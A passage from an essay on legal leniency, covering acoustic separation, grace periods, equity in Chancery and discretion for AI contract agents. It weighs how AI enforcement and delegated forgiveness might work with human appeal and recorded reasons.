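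Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, explains why a legal system might benefit from telling the public one thing and officials another. He distinguishes conduct rules, which guide the public's behavior, from decision rules, which guide how officials treat people who have misbehaved. He imagines the public and the officials in separate soundproof rooms, each group hearing only its own rules, and calls this acoustic separation.

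His main example is duress, a defence for people who commit crimes under threat. Its opponents say the law should be firmest when the temptation to commit a crime is strongest. Its supporters say it is unfair to punish people for giving in to pressure that the judge might not have resisted either. If the public and judges were in separate rooms, the law could be both firm and fair. The public would hear only that the crime was forbidden, and judges would hear that they should excuse people who had acted under duress.

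Separation is only partial in real societies, but Dan-Cohen thinks the law sometimes takes advantage of it. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) gives the example of judges who boldly announce that ignorance of the law is no excuse, then excuse an ignorant defendant in technical language that few non-lawyers would understand.

Dan-Cohen noticed that even in his imaginary world, people might guess the decision rules from the pattern of results. AI agents would make this much easier. Consider a card company that charges $30 for a late payment but cancels the fee for anyone who asks. Each month 50 customers pay late by accident, ten of them ask, and the company collects $1,200 from the other 40. If every customer has an agent that knows to ask, the company collects nothing, and some customers may start paying late on purpose. The company will probably stop cancelling fees or find another way to recover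 the money.

The old policy rewarded people who knew how to complain, so the loss isn't entirely regrettable. A clause allowing one free late payment a year would help the 40 who never asked, and nobody could use it every month.

Publicizing an exception does more harm when people can arrange to qualify for it. Few people would seek out a violent threat to gain a duress defence, though some might falsely claim they had been threatened. Openly excusing ignorance of the law is riskier, because people can choose not to find out what the law requires. Contracts can make similar distinctions. For example, a hospital record is a better ground for delaying a payment than a customer's statement that money is tight.

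Secret leniency is also harder to justify in contracts than in criminal law. Dan-Cohen observes that nobody is likely to complain when a court doesn't impose a punishment they expected. But if an arbitrator secretly allowed every supplier two extra days, the buyers would lose something they had paid for. Only the buyer can fairly be lenient without announcing it in advance, because the right to on-time delivery belongs to the buyer.

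Dan-Cohen concludes that sending different messages to the public and to officials is compatible with the rule of law, but that this doesn't settle whether the practice is legitimate. A practical compromise would be to hide the exact enforcement threshold from drivers but show it to an independent auditor, who could check that officials apply it equally.

### Favours that nobody owed

When the jam maker's manager forgave a late delivery, the glassworks also learned something about its customer that it would not have learned from the same decision under a contract allowing two days of grace.

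Suppose the glassworks thinks the jam maker is equally likely to be a cooperative customer or a hard-nosed one. A cooperative customer forgives 80% of the late deliveries it notices, and a hard-nosed one forgives 20%. If the jam maker notices every late delivery and forgives this one, the chance that it is cooperative rises from 50% to 80%. If the contract had required the jam maker to accept the late jars, the chance would stay at 50%.

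Better detection can make forgiveness more informative. If the jam maker misses half of all late deliveries, it will fail to charge for 90% of them if it is cooperative and 60% if it is hard-nosed. Hearing nothing then raises the chance that it is cooperative only from 50% to 60%, because it may not have noticed the delay. An agent that detected every breach and left the manager free to forgive it would remove that doubt. If the supplier were told that the jars were two days late and that the manager had cancelled the $500 charge, it would be unlikely to think the delay had gone unnoticed, though some suppliers might take the message as a reminder that they now owed a favour.

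A company can still be generous when the contract already includes some tolerance. If the contract allows two days of grace, the jam maker can still forgive a third day's delay. Goodwill is more likely to disappear if every company gives its agent the same standing instruction to forgive charges below $500. A supplier that was forgiven would then learn that the customer had this policy, but little about how the customer regarded that supplier in particular.

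### Equity and the cases nobody foresaw

None of these clauses helps with a problem the drafters didn't think of. Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be written in general terms, and that some cases won't fit them even if the lawmaker did nothing wrong. His remedy was equity, which corrects the law according to what the lawmaker would have said about the case. He compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of a stone.

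English law developed a separate court, the Court of Chancery, for such corrections. Under the ordinary law of mortgages, a borrower who missed the repayment date by a day could lose the land for good. From the seventeenth century, Chancery regularly let borrowers recover their land by paying late, with interest. The repayment term was clear, so a machine that enforced it accurately would have left the land with the lender.

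In *Equity as Meta-Law*, the legal scholar Henry Smith (2021) gives equity another purpose. He treats it as law about law, which applies when the ordinary rules produce a bad result. He argues that one of its main uses is to stop opportunists from misusing rules. Ordinary law can then stay fairly simple, because its rules don't have to cover every trick.

In property law, a court may let a building stay and make its owner pay the neighbour if the owner honestly misjudged the boundary by a few inches. If the owner built over the line deliberately, expecting to pay, the court can order the building torn down. A written exception for small encroachments would protect the deliberate builder as well as the honest one.

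The same idea could limit the abuse of grace periods. If the glassworks delivers on Wednesday every week because it serves other customers first, it complies with the clause but defeats its purpose. A judge applying equity could refuse it the extra days while granting them to a supplier with a broken furnace.

*A Safety Valve Model of Equity as Anti-Opportunism* (Ayotte, Friedman and Smith, 2023) supports this with a simple model of contracting. Simple, imperfect rules give the best possible result when nobody tries to exploit them. When opportunists are present, a more flexible system can do better, although they can exploit that too, by playing on judges' sympathy.

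### Giving an AI agent the power to excuse

An AI agent could hold some of this power, but it would need explicit permission. Models without clear authority to make exceptions rarely made them, while a model running a shop gave away too much to customers who argued. Training on examples helped, so a company could start by recording how its own managers decide on exceptions.

The agent should record a reason that somebody else can check. Under New Zealand Police's *Speed enforcement*, an officer generally shouldn't give a speeding driver a written warning unless there is an exceptional circumstance, which the officer must record on the notice. The terms could similarly require an agent to state which fact made a case unusual and why the drafters would probably have wanted an exception.

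If an agent must record its reasons and treat similar cases alike, its exceptions become predictable, and people can exploit them like any other published margin. Equity in the Court of Chancery became more predictable in a similar way. In the seventeenth century, the lawyer John Selden complained that it varied from one Lord Chancellor to the next, like a unit of measurement based on the Chancellor's foot. Later judges relied on precedent, which made equity more consistent but also more rigid. An agent's owner can accept that rigidity for common exceptions by adding them to the contract, much as regulators rewrote the truckers' break rule after logging devices exposed its faults. The agent's discretion would then mostly apply to new cases.

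The agent's limits should depend on whom its decision hurts. If the jam maker's own agent forgives a $500 charge, only the jam maker loses money, so a cap on the total it can forgive may be enough. A neutral agent that excuses the glassworks is riskier because it takes $500 from the jam maker. Letting an agent act against a suspected opportunist would be riskier still, because the agent would be denying a right the contract clearly grants based on its inference about someone's motives. Delivery records can reveal a suspicious pattern, but a person should hear the glassworks' explanation before the glassworks loses its grace period.

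Excusing one breach can also cause others. If the jam maker needs the jars to fill a supermarket's order by Thursday, giving the glassworks two extra days may put the jam maker in breach too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Equity in Corporate Law* compares such problems to a spider's web, where pulling one strand changes the tension elsewhere. An agent that sees only one contract will miss these effects, so its instructions should require it to ask about them.

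Either side should be able to appeal to someone other than a copy of the same model, which might repeat the mistake. The appeal has to cost less than the sum in dispute, and for larger sums, it should come before the money is transferred. A company could reasonably follow football's example by automating clear cases and sending close or unusual ones to a person. At the 2026 World Cup, software alerted officials immediately when a player was more than 10 cm offside, according to TNT Sports' *Updated semi-automated offside technology will be introduced at World Cup* (2026). Players less than 10 cm ahead could still be offside, so the threshold was not a tolerance. In the Premier League's system, a video referee must confirm that the software has chosen the right moment and players, and officials decide whether an offside player who never touched the ball was interfering with an opponent.

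### Who gets tolerance in writing

Two firms of similar size can negotiate grace periods and pay for them through the price, but a customer who clicks "accept" can't. The customer may still have benefited from slack, because nobody at the company bothered to chase a payment that was three days late. If AI makes chasing late payments free, the company has little reason to replace that slack with a written right. Car manufacturers gave their suppliers few rights in the contracts Macaulay studied, and consumers usually have even less influence than those suppliers.

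Competition may do little to get tolerance written into the terms, even if customers read them. Suppose a week's grace costs a lender $30 whenever a borrower uses it, and 10% of borrowers would use it. If every lender offered it, the average cost would be $3 per borrower. But a lender that offers it alone will attract people who expect to pay late. If 40% of its borrowers use the extra week, the cost rises to $12 per borrower, and punctual borrowers will leave for a cheaper lender. So every lender may leave out a term that most borrowers would happily pay $3 for.

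Mandatory law, which applies whatever the contract says, can solve this problem by requiring all lenders to offer the same protection. American states generally require life insurers to allow about a month for a late premium before they end a policy. In Britain, a lender must give a borrower who misses a payment at least 14 days to pay before ending a regulated consumer loan for that reason. If the borrower pays in time, the law treats the breach as if it had never happened. Perfect enforcement would help these borrowers, because an agent that read the law correctly would have to allow the 14 days even if the contract didn't mention them.

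Lawmakers can also give judges discretion instead of setting a fixed period. French judges may postpone or spread out a debtor's payments for up to two years, after considering the debtor's situation and the creditor's needs, and a contract can't take this power away. English lenders once used clauses that made borrowers give up their right to recover mortgaged land, but the Court of Chancery refused to enforce them. If courts enforced such clauses, the stronger party could remove these protections by adding a clause to its standard terms.

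Leniency costs lenders money even when the law requires it, so borrowers may pay higher interest or lose access to loans. The lock on Ugandan solar systems made it viable to lend to families who might otherwise have got no loan. Banning the lock could have hurt these families, but requiring it to leave enough power for a lamp might have preserved most of the incentive to repay. Lawmakers would need to test how much leniency borrowers would want if they had to pay its full price.
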